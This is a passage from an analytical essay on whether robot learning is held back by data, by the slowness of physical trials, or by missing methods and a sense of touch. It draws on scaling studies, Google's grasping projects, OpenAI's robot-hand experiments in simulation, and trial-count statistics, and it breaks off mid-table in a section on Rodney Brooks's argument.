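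Ambi's figures also fit the calendar year. Twenty-two calendar years is about 193,000 hours, which works out at one package every seven seconds. If they were working years, each robot would have to sort a package every 1.6 seconds, which is hard to believe. So:

100,000 years × 8,760 hours = 876 million hours

By the same count, the half a million hours of data that the robotics company Generalist had collected by April 2026 equal about 57 years. The estimated time needed to close the gap depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

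| Rate of collection | Hours a year | Time to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist in November 2025: 10,000 hours a week | 520,000 | About 1,700 years |
| The data company Micro1 in April 2026: 160,000 hours a month | 1.9 million | About 460 years |
| The Chinese retailer JD's plan: 10 million hours in two years | 5 million | About 175 years |
| One million hours, growing tenfold every year | Rising | About 3 years |

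The tenfold growth in the last row comes from an analyst at a Chinese brokerage, who said the founder of a data firm had told him that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic need about a million hours now and will need more than ten million next year (郑, 2026, *机器人开始“补脑”，卡在数据和算力上*). The founder sells this data, and his forecast covers one year, but closing the gap would take three consecutive years of tenfold growth. Another brokerage, Zheshang Securities, expects the market for robot training data to grow about ninefold in 2027, from 2.1 billion to 19.3 billion yuan, and then to take until 2030 to grow ninefold again. Hours could grow faster than spending if prices fall.

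Finding enough people is not an obvious obstacle. Micro1's 4,000 contractors each send in about 40 hours of recordings a month. At that pace, 1.8 million people could record Goldberg's target in a year. JD alone has talked of enlisting up to 600,000.

The target is the weaker part of the estimate. Goldberg treats an hour of reading and an hour of robot movement as equivalent, but nobody has shown that they teach a model equal amounts. An hour of folding towels contains far more raw data than 15,000 words, but probably much less variety. There is also no reason why a robot with competent hands should need as much training data as a chatbot, which has learned about subjects as varied as medieval history and tax law. The figure of 876 million hours is most useful for showing how small the robot datasets of 2025 were, and it gives little idea of how much data would be enough.

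### What happened when the data grew

Generalist has tested the view with two models trained on very large datasets. In November 2025 it introduced GEN-0, a robot foundation model, which is a large model trained on many tasks before developers adapt it to particular ones. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a dataset of 270,000 hours, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week, and said in a heading that data no longer limited robotics.

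The evidence for this is a set of curves. Generalist trained copies of the model on different amounts of data, adapted each copy to 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food, and measured how well it predicted the next movement in recordings it had not seen. The error fell along a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. With a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, so developers can estimate how much data they would need to reach a given error. A model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) soon stopped improving with more data, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve.

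Prediction error can fall without the robot becoming able to do more, because the error is an average over every moment of a recording, and a few moments usually decide whether the task succeeds. A robot reaching for a glass can safely be a centimetre off halfway there, but the same mistake as its fingers close may break the glass. Mistakes also accumulate when the robot acts for itself, because each one takes it further from the situations in the recordings. But in Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, models with more data in the first stage did succeed more often. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, also required more than 550 hours of data on the particular task.

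In April 2026 the company reduced that requirement to about an hour. Generalist trained GEN-1 on over half a million hours from wearable devices, with no robot data at all, and then adapted it to each task with about an hour of robot data. It reported average success of 99%, against 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 that skipped the first stage of training. These averages match the three tasks for which the company published separate results:

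| Task | No first stage | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, and another folded 86 T-shirts without help. These results are far better than what general robot models could do two years earlier, but they come from Generalist itself, which also chose the tasks. The company acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs would require a higher rate than that.

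The comparison between no first stage and GEN-0 is good evidence that recordings of people help robots. The further rise to 99% is harder to attribute to data, because Generalist also used more computing power, let the robots learn from their own attempts, and changed how the model runs.

Researchers at Nvidia isolated the effect of data better in *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They trained otherwise similar models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, then gave each model up to 100 teleoperated examples of each of five difficult tasks, such as unscrewing bottle caps and drawing liquid into a syringe. With more video, the average score on a real two-handed robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score includes partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded. For example, a robot that picks up tongs but fails to grasp the fruit with them still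 earns 0.4.

Prediction error in this experiment fell in a nearly perfect straight line against the logarithm of the data:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours, but the unit is presumably thousands of hours, because the error would otherwise be negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. Even with that correction, the line reaches zero error at a few million hours, so it must flatten before then. Goldberg's target is hundreds of times that many hours.

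With only one robot demonstration of each new task, Zheng and colleagues' best model scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. It also needed 100 matching human demonstrations for each object, and an intermediate training stage that used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data collected with the same cameras. Models trained without the intermediate stage failed.

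*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), led from Tsinghua University, found smaller gains from more data. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human recordings a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours, which was all that remained after filtering 18,000 hours of raw video. Predictions of where the wrist would go improved by up to a fifth, but predictions of finger positions did not improve consistently. In simulated kitchens, the success rate of a vision-language-action model rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, or from 92 to 105 successes in 240 attempts, a difference that could easily be luck. A second type of model, which also predicts how the scene will look, improved by a similar amount.

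Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups described the hand. Yuan and colleagues had their models predict the position of each fingertip. Zheng and colleagues tried this too, but small errors in fingertip position led to impossible hand shapes and dropped objects, so they trained on joint angles instead. They also had over ten times as much video. Still, finger movement matters most here, and wearable-device data captures it worse than any other part of manipulation.

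### Tasks the robot has not seen

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, collected results from across the field. They went through 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power and reported success rates. In 131 experiments on data, the failure rate fell with a median exponent of 0.217. To halve the failure rate, a developer would need:

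2^(1/0.217) ≈ 24 times the data

The figure is very different for familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Tasks | Experiments | Average exponent | Data needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times |
| Unseen | 27 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Unseen, leaving out poor fits | 18 | 0.215 | 25 times |

Even on the most favourable reading, unfamiliar tasks need about four times as much data as familiar ones, and a general-purpose robot will face unfamiliar tasks every day.

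These curves are unreliable when extrapolated far. The best results in the experiments averaged 67% success. Reaching 99% would mean cutting failures 33-fold, which at the median exponent would take about ten million times the data. That estimate is itself unreliable, because most of the experiments covered only a tenfold range, often with two or three data points. GEN-1 had less than twice as much data as GEN-0. On the median curve, its failure rate should have fallen from 36% to about 31%, but it fell to 1%. Better methods and more practice on the particular tasks must account for most of the difference, unless Generalist's data is far more useful than the field's average.

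Outside tests from 2026 show how robot models perform without such practice. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested everyday physical reasoning in five general robot models that had received no training on its tasks. None succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and success fell below 20% when something hid or covered the object. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test, the research team's own model scored 53.9% in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. The models in *InstructMove* (2026) were good at finding new kinds of object but often failed to pick them up. This fits their training, since they learned to recognise objects from billions of pictures and to grasp them from far fewer examples.

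Robots also do worse in new homes. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Gemma, a Google language model, controlled a simulated household robot. The robot completed 60.3% of a set of tasks in the main house and 42.0% of the same tasks in ten other homes, although a scripted program had shown that all of them were possible. The experiment tests planning more than learned hand movements.

Tests on real robots are scarcer because they take so long. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) used more than 600 paired trials across seven academic institutions to rank seven models. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a real-robot test, an older imitation-learning method called ACT succeeded in 18% of familiar trials and 8% of unfamiliar ones. ACT does not use large-scale training, so this result is a baseline and does not show how well training on large datasets works. The research institute Epoch AI concluded in its review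 of robot capabilities that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places and tasks, and that this is the main bottleneck. It advised readers to assume no transfer unless somebody has shown it.

### People need far less

An 18-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 105,000 waking hours, many of them spent sitting in classrooms. GEN-1 was trained on almost five times as many hours, all of physical work. Goldberg's target is more than 8,000 times the 18-year-old's waking hours. If a teenager can learn to use an unfamiliar kitchen in an afternoon, GEN-1's half a million hours should be plenty.

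The usual reply is that children have a head start. If Moravec was right about evolution, a child inherits a brain already well organised for seeing and moving, and no robot inherits anything comparable. Each hour of a child's experience also provides more information. Children feel the weight and slipperiness of what they pick up, choose what to try next, and find out at once whether it worked. A model trained on head-camera video gets none of this. The video shows somebody else's hands succeeding, usually without a mistake to learn from.

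Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the underlying problem is something other than a lack of data. Robots lack a good starting point, a sense of touch or an efficient way of learning, on this account, and developers are using enormous quantities of data to make up for it. More data may still be the quickest way to a capable robot, but it can't be the only way, since people manage without it.

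### Variety and quality

Hours may also be a poor measure of training data. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that repeating the same clip a hundred thousand times would produce a hundred thousand hours of data but hardly any useful information.

Experiments support him. Sartor and Thompson describe a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that increased the number of different objects and environments in the training data. The exponents were between 0.446 and 0.844, so multiplying the objects or environments by roughly two to five would halve the failures. The typical experiment needed 24 times as many demonstrations to do the same. Yuan and colleagues found that a single source of data gave wrist errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as a mixture of sources of about the same size, though they note that the robot data also differed. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also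 found a separate benefit from variety in its controlled comparisons.

Generalist says that quality and variety matter more than volume, even though it has a large dataset itself. Its published evidence is thin. It compared eight datasets from different suppliers, and the best and worst differed by only about 5% in prediction error on tests of dexterity. Without the sizes of those datasets, outsiders can't tell how the effect of quality compares with that of volume.

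One dissenter is Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes robots that scan warehouse shelves. He argued in Lichtenberg (2026), *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, that useful data is repetitive and boring. He sells such data, which is probably what a customer needs to keep track of one warehouse, but a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen needs training data from many kitchens.

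If variety is what counts, a few million well-chosen hours could be more useful than hundreds of millions of similar ones, so the shortage is in one way less severe than it looks from Goldberg's number. It is worse in another way, because rare situations are also rare in recordings, and collectors get fewer new ones from each additional hour.

### Was it only a matter of money?

For decades hardly anyone paid for robot data on a large scale, and once investors did, the data arrived quickly. Goldberg's largest dataset in August 2025 held about one year of data, or some 9,000 hours. Generalist had 270,000 hours by November 2025 and over half a million by April 2026. *Open-HumanWAM* reports that a model called Dyna-2 used a million hours of human video. Figure, an American humanoid maker, launched an app in August 2026 that pays people to film their chores, and by October its users had uploaded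 37.5 million clips. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that three of the leading AI laboratories are customers of Memories.ai, a start-up that recruits gig workers with cameras.

Large investors could afford these sums. Goldberg's 876 million hours would cost roughly $12 billion to $38 billion at 100 to 300 yuan an hour. According to Lichtenberg, venture capitalists put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026. Teleoperation would cost $60 billion to $125 billion for the same number of hours, a large sum for an industry with so little revenue.

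The shortage was partly a decision not to spend money on data, but there were good reasons for it. Data is worth buying only if a model can learn from it, and Generalist's smaller models stopped improving when they got too much data. Zheng and colleagues trained their model on 256 of Nvidia's most powerful processors. In 1999, no model could have learned from half a million hours of video, so the lack of data in those years can't be separated from the lack of computing power. Probably no investor would have paid for that much video, either, before the success of language models showed how much a large dataset could do.

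The total also grew fast because most of the new hours are recordings of people, whereas Goldberg was counting recordings of robots. Nvidia's GR00T 2 shows how much recordings of people currently help. 易 reports that the model's average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the human video in its training increased from nothing to over 400,000 hours, about as many as a person is awake in 68 years. Despite this gain, many tasks remained unfinished.

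Buyers have started to ask again for teleoperated data from real robots, which costs three to five times as much as cheaper kinds. The analyst quoted by 郑 expects the share of data recorded on real robots in the later stages of training to rise from 5–10% in 2026 to 20% or more in 2027, and demand for touch sensors to grow as well. Buyers' willingness to pay more for teleoperated data suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the number of hours.

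## The view that physical trials are too slow, and how far simulation replaces them

Recordings of people mostly show tasks done successfully. To learn from its own mistakes, a robot has to attempt the task itself, and some researchers think robots have had too few such attempts. Hanson had asked Moravec about the cost of physical trials. Cheaper computers do little to reduce that cost, so robots will be slow to learn skills that take a great many attempts. Robots can instead practise in simulation, where an attempt takes only computer time.

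### Why a trial is hard to speed up

A dropped glass takes the same time to reach the floor however fast the robot's computer is. Engineers can make an arm move faster, but water, dough and cloth still move at their own speed, and a faster arm is more likely to knock things over. Each trial also occupies a robot from start to finish.

After each trial, somebody has to put everything back, which roboticists call a reset. Picking objects out of a bin is easy to practise because the robot can drop each object back in and start again. Most chores are harder to reset. After washing a plate, the robot needs another dirty one, and after cooking an egg, it needs a raw one.

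Trials also wear robots out. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a large experiment at Google, the grippers wore down unevenly over several months and ended up with different shapes. OpenAI had worse trouble with a five-fingered hand, and *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) lists breakages among the main problems. Repairs took time and often changed the hand slightly, so later trials were not on quite the same robot. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to the Economist survey in the Hindustan Times. At one bend a second, testing a wire to that standard takes about 230 days.

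Some trials are too dangerous to run at all. For example, a robot can't safely learn to carry hot oil by trial and error, because it would spill some while learning.

### How many trials it takes to be sure

Even a robot that has finished learning needs a lot of trials, because its makers have to find out how often it fails. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, testers need a run so long that a robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

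(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

At two minutes each, 3,000 trials take about 100 hours of robot time. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,750 trials. The robot also has to be much better than the standard to have a fair chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 without a failure less than a quarter of the time.

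A failure rate of 0.1% is a reasonable standard for a home robot, since one that did a hundred small tasks a day would still fail about every ten days.

The same arithmetic applies to the long runs that companies report. If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. The factory humanoid that completed 2,283 tasks without error therefore probably fails less than 0.13% of the time, and Generalist's block-packing robot, with 1,800 successes in a row, less than 0.17%. These limits apply only to the same task in the same place, and they assume that the company did not pick its best run to report.

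Developers more often want to know whether a new version of the software is better than the old one. A standard formula gives the number of trials each version needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For 90% and 92%:

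n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each version | Total robot time at two minutes a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 99% | About 100 | 6 hours |
| 90% and 95% | About 430 | 29 hours |
| 90% and 92% | About 3,200 | 214 hours |
| 99% and 99.5% | About 4,700 | 311 hours |

Tech Times cites an industry estimate from March 2026 that an hour of teleoperation costs $118 with everything included. A test trial also needs a robot and usually a person to look after it, so at a similar rate the 214 robot-hours needed to compare 90% with 92% would cost about $25,000. A robotics team could afford that once, but software improves through hundreds of small changes, and the team can't spend that many hours on each. Teams instead run ten or twenty trials, which show only large differences, so they probably discard many small improvements without noticing.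 The developers of a language model can test two versions on thousands of questions in parallel and have the results the same day.

### Google's robots

Google has run some of the largest projects to speed up physical trials by using many robots at once. Levine and colleagues used between 6 and 14 robot arms to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. Over two months the arms made about 800,000 attempts, or some 13,000 a day. People only had to swap the objects and switch the system on.

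The robots checked for themselves whether each grasp had succeeded. If the gripper's fingers had not closed completely, they were probably holding something. For thin objects, the robot dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin before and after. A neural network learned from these results to estimate how likely a grasp was to succeed, given a camera image and a proposed gripper movement. To choose a movement, the robot used the network to score 64 random candidates, generated 64 more that resembled the best six, and repeated this until it had a good one. It chose a new movement two to five times a second, so it could correct itself as objects shifted.

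Arms that moved at random failed on 70–90% of their grasps. The trained system failed on 20% of its attempts at unfamiliar objects, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system. In a harder test, where the robot had to empty the bin, the failure rate over 30 grasps fell from 47.5% after training on roughly the first eighth of the attempts to 17.5% after training on all of them. If that trend continued, reducing the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 47,000 times as many attempts, or more than 7,000 years at the same pace.

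A better method broke the trend within about two years. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. Their robots earned 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for each step taken. The network learned to estimate the total future reward Q for taking action a in situation s:

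Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The second term is the value of the best next action, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because an action's value includes the later rewards it makes possible, the robots learned to prepare for a grasp, for example by separating blocks that lay too close together or knocking over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up.

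Seven robots made 580,000 attempts over four months, and the network trained on them picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. The robots then made 28,000 more attempts, less than a twentieth of the total, using the latest version of the network, and success rose to 96%. These later attempts probably helped so much because they exposed the current network's errors, which old recordings can't do. The 2016 method succeeded 78% of the time on the same test, although it was trained on more attempts.

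The four months included only about 800 robot-hours, or about five seconds per attempt, so the figure may leave out some of the resetting and waiting. Even so, the time real trials took affected how Kalashnikov and colleagues did their research. They tried out ideas in simulation first. When they compared design choices on real robots, they trained every version on the same old recordings, because collecting new attempts for each one would have taken too long.

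Both projects taught robots one skill. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a single model to follow 744 instructions in an office kitchen, such as "place water bottle upright". If each instruction had taken as much practice as grasping did in QT-Opt, 13 robots would have needed more than five years of non-stop work. That estimate is too high, because a robot that can pick up a can has already learned most of what it needs to pick up a bottle. Even so, Google's researchers used human demonstrations for this project instead of trial and error, and collected about 130,000 of them with 13 robots in 17 months.

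| | Grasping robots, 2016 | QT-Opt, 2018 | RT-1, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 6 to 14 | 7 | 13 |
| Duration | 2 months | 4 months | 17 months |
| Attempts or demonstrations | About 800,000 attempts | About 608,000 attempts | About 130,000 demonstrations |
| What the robots learned | Picking objects from a bin | Picking objects from a bin | 744 kitchen instructions |
| Success | 80% on unfamiliar objects | 96% on unfamiliar objects | 97% on familiar instructions, 76% on new ones |

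The 76% is less impressive than it looks, because the 21 new instructions combined verbs and objects that the model had already seen separately. Success fell to 59% when the researchers changed the background, for instance by moving to a new kitchen or covering the counter with a patterned tablecloth. The full evaluation took over 3,000 trials on real robots, covering several models and many kinds of test.

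Brohan and colleagues also tried to reuse the earlier trials. They trained a copy of their model on 209,000 successful QT-Opt grasps, made by a different kind of arm, and it failed every time on their own robot. When they mixed the old grasps with their demonstrations, success at picking objects from a bin rose from 22% to 39%. So old trials can help a new robot, but here they weren't enough on their own.

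### How a robot learns in simulation

Practising in simulation would remove most of these problems. A simulated robot never wears out, a program can reset the scene instantly, and a thousand copies of the robot can practise at once. Simulation is the most direct way to turn cheap computing into skill, and if it worked for every task, slow physical trials would not hold robots back for long.

A robot trained in simulation often does worse on real hardware, a problem roboticists call the simulation-to-reality gap. A learning program relies on whatever works in its simulator, including the simulator's mistakes. If simulated rubber grips slightly too well, for example, the program learns to hold things too loosely.

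OpenAI's hand project dealt with this by training in a great many slightly different simulations. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted a five-fingered hand to turn a block in its palm until a chosen face pointed the right way, and then do it again with a new target. They first built a simulated copy of the hand and the block and adjusted it to match measurements from the real hand. The program then learned by reinforcement, with this reward at each moment:

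rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

Here d is the angle between the block's current position and the target, so the program received a reward for every turn toward the target. It also gained 5 points for reaching the target and lost 20 for dropping the block.

Each time a simulated hand started again, the simulator changed the physics at random.

| Property | Range, compared with the starting value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95–105% |
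| Weight of the block and the parts of the hand | 50–150% |
| Friction between surfaces | 70–130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30–300% |
| Strength of response in the joints | 75–150% |

The simulator also varied gravity, delayed some commands, added noise to the measurements and gave the block small random pushes. A program that can turn the block under all these conditions has a good chance of turning it with the real hand, because the real hand amounts to one more variation.

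The program also needed a memory. No single way of moving suits both a heavy slippery block and a light sticky one, so the program has to work out from the block's response which kind it is holding. After the program had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the program with a memory managed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with about 3 for programs without one.

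A separate network learned to estimate the block's position from three cameras. It trained only on computer-generated pictures, with random lighting, colours and camera angles. The team then connected both networks to the real hand with no further training.

### What OpenAI's hand could do

The simulation ran on 6,144 processor cores and produced about two years of practice an hour. The program needed about three years of practice, or an hour and a half of real time, to master the simulated task without random variation, and about 100 years, or 50 hours, with it.

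Random variation in training was essential to performance on the real hand. The program trained without it made a median of 0 successful turns before dropping the block or running out of time, compared with 13 for the program trained with all the variations. That second program still did much worse on the real hand than in simulation, where its median was 50, the most the test allowed. Its ten real trials ranged from 1 turn to 50.

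Some of the failures came from details missing from the simulator, such as a screw hole on the hand that sometimes caught the edge of an object. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the median was 5, and with a ball the hand managed only a few turns in a row. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but the team didn't use them because their readings were too hard to simulate. The team tracked the fingertips with 16 motion-capture cameras placed around the cage that held the hand.

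A year later OpenAI had the same type of hand solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the trained program only had to make the hand carry out the moves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the random variation. Training began in a single simulated world, and the system widened the ranges of variation whenever the trained program did well. That program accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each.

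In ten trials on the real hand, the best version finished a fully scrambled cube twice and got at least halfway six times. The cube contained sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it got halfway twice and never finished. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

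A full scramble took 43 steps, counting both turning a face and flipping the whole cube. If each step was equally hard, a 20% chance of finishing means that each one succeeded about 96% of the time:

0.963⁴³ ≈ 0.20

To finish 95% of the time, the hand would need to succeed on 99.88% of its steps, failing about a thirtieth as often as it did. The scramble was close to the hardest possible, and most cubes need fewer turns, but failures add up in the same way over the steps of a household chore.

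Akkaya and colleagues also returned to the block task, and their results give the clearest evidence on whether more simulation can replace real trials. Each row below is based on ten trials with the real hand.

| Program | Average turns in simulation | Average turns on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 program, as first tested | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 program, on the modified hand | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
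| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days' training | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

More computing clearly helped, which supports Moravec. With wide enough variation and enough practice, the median rose from 2 to 42, and the team did not adjust the simulator by hand for this task. But real trials were still necessary, because the simulated scores did not show which program would work on the real hand. In the table, the program with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one with automatic ranges after the same training time, but far worse on the real hand.

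The second row shows how sensitive the results were to changes in the hardware. Between the two papers, the team improved the hand by putting more rubber on the fingertips and reducing the strain on its tendons. On the modified hand, the median for the unchanged 2018 program fell from 13 to 2. A company that sells robots will also change their parts from time to time, and it may have to retrain and retest the software each time.

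OpenAI gave up this work in October 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, disclosed the closure the following July. He said that a shortage of data had held robotics back and that the company could progress much faster in fields where data was plentiful. The team had 13,000 years of simulated practice, so it presumably lacked data from real robots. The closure doesn't show that simulation had reached its limit. The results on the block were still improving, and a company that had just trained GPT-3 had good reason to move its people to language models even if the hand was doing well. OpenAI later set up another robotics team, which it closed in 2026.

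### Why walking is easier to simulate than grasping

Simulation has worked much better for walking than for handling objects. Goldberg wrote in 2025 that simulated practice works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation.

One reason is that a walking robot mostly has to deal with its own body, and its makers know the weight of every part and the strength of every motor. Its feet touch the ground in a few places, the ground usually stays still, and the robot can often correct a small slip with its next step. A robot that handles objects has to deal with things other people made. They may be soft, wet, half full or about to fall apart, and they move when the robot touches them.

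Contact is also very hard to model. Goldberg pointed out that the places where fingers and object touch are small and keep changing, that materials bend slightly under pressure, and that friction depends on irregularities too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The simulator that OpenAI used for its hand treated the fingers and the block as rigid, although real rubber fingertips are not. Tech Times lists damp surfaces, soft fabric and half-filled cups, all of which a robot would meet when doing the dishes, among the things that simulators still handled badly in 2026.

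Acrobatics may also be less impressive than it looks. An acrobatic robot can crash at an unexpected kerb, which Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem, according to the Hindustan Times. The robot is repeating a practised routine, so its backflip is closer to a factory robot's programmed motion than to clearing a table. Adding random obstacles to the simulation helps with kerbs, but developers have to think of each kind of obstacle first.

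### Newer simulators and world models

Getting enough computing power for simulated practice has become much easier since 2018. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes an Nvidia simulator that runs on graphics processors, and uses it to reproduce OpenAI's block-turning task. Any well-equipped laboratory can now give a simulated hand the practice that once took OpenAI thousands of processor cores. If the amount of simulated practice had been the main obstacle, competent robot hands should have followed within a few years.

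The method for moving a program from simulation to a real robot has changed less. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines simulated training with models trained on images and text. Its program gets no practice on the real robot, so the training prepares it by varying the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints between 0.3 and 3 times their normal values and adding noise to the sensors and movements. OpenAI used the same range for damping seven years earlier.

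Simulation may be more useful as a supplement to real experience than as a replacement for it. Brohan and colleagues examined this in their kitchen project. They added simulated recordings of objects missing from the model's real demonstrations, then tested the model on the real objects using real robots.

| Test on real robots | Real demonstrations only | With simulated recordings added |
|---|---|---|
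| Objects from the real demonstrations | 92% | 90% |
| Objects seen only in simulation, in tasks practised there | 23% | 87% |
| Objects seen only in simulation, in tasks not practised with them | 7% | 33% |

The second row shows a large improvement that nearly closes the gap, but those tasks only involved picking things up and moving them next to other things. The model had already learned from real demonstrations how to grip objects of this kind, so it mainly had to learn from simulation what the new ones looked like. Simulators reproduce appearance much better than friction. The third row shows how much less the simulated recordings helped when the robot had to do something new with the object.

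Many developers now hope to avoid writing the physics by hand by using world models, which are learned models that predict what a scene will look like after an action. A robot's software proposes a movement, the world model generates the next pictures, and the software learns from the outcome. Developers don't have to write equations for how a damp sponge behaves, provided the model has been trained on enough examples. The driverless-car companies Wayve and Waymo already use world models to prepare their cars for outlandish situations, as the Hindustan Times describes, and robot makers are following them.

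Driving is easier to simulate than manipulation. A car is supposed to avoid touching things, so its world model doesn't have to predict the effects of contact accurately. Manipulation consists almost entirely of contact, and the forces that matter aren't visible in a picture. A world model trained mainly on videos of people lifting cups successfully may predict that the cup will rise whenever a hand closes around it. A robot that practised in that model would learn that any grip works.

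World models are also poor at simulating situations outside their training data, as the Hindustan Times notes. A hand-programmed physics simulator applies the same laws in a new kitchen, even if it gets the friction wrong. A world model can improve only as its developers collect more recordings, and it needs recordings of failures to learn what a bad grip looks like. Recordings of failures come mostly from robots attempting real tasks, so a world model helps developers get more from each physical trial, but they still need to run trials.

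### Cheaper trials

Physical trials have also become cheaper. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 to 166,400 yuan, according to the Hindustan Times. Tech Times cites an estimate that the hourly cost of teleoperation fell from about $340 in early 2024 to $118 by March 2026. On that estimate, the cost halved roughly every 16 months, not much slower than the yearly halving Moravec expected for computing power.

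Large fleets can also make up for slow trials. If 10,000 robots each made one attempt every two minutes, they would make 800,000 attempts, as many as Google's 2016 experiment, in less than three hours. 1X has already sold that many humanoids. However, its customers expect help with housework and will not want to reset the kitchen after each failed attempt.

The most promising arrangement is for customers to pay for the trials. Goldberg reports that Ambi's parcel-sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out. The company's figures work out to one package every seven seconds, so the failure rate is somewhat under 1%. A warehouse can tolerate that because a dropped parcel costs very little, and Ambi gets a recording of every mistake. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, is trying the same thing in homes, where it charges customers $60 an hour for cleaning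 by a humanoid robot.

Adding robots does not shorten a test for faults that appear only after months of use. Moravec thought customers would expect six months without a serious mistake. To show with 95% confidence that a robot averages at least that long between mistakes, its makers need about 18 robot-months of operation without one. Eighteen robots could complete that in one month, but the test would miss a cable that usually breaks in the fifth month.

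## The view that methods and the sense of touch are missing

More trials help only if the robot can sense what went wrong. A person feels a wet glass begin to slide and tightens their grip before it falls. Most robots have little or no sense of touch in their fingers, and the hand often blocks their cameras' view of where the fingers meet the glass. Some roboticists think this missing sense, and the lack of good methods for using it, have held robots back more than slow computers or small datasets.

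Moravec based his forecasts on the computation needed for vision. They don't account for the missing sense of touch, which a faster computer can't supply because it can't process signals that no sensor collects.

### Brooks's case for touch

Rodney Brooks, who led a robotics group at MIT and co-founded iRobot, makes this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He has a commercial interest, because his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

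Humanoid makers promise robots that can take over people's jobs without anyone rearranging the workplace, so the robots need hands about as good as a person's. Tesla and Figure hope to achieve this by training their robots on video of people at work. They are copying an approach that worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language, where developers gave a learning program huge amounts of data and let it find the patterns.

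Brooks's reply is that people had already done much of the work in all three fields, by deciding how to capture and prepare the data:

| Field | What people designed before the learning began | Where the design came from |
|---|---|---|
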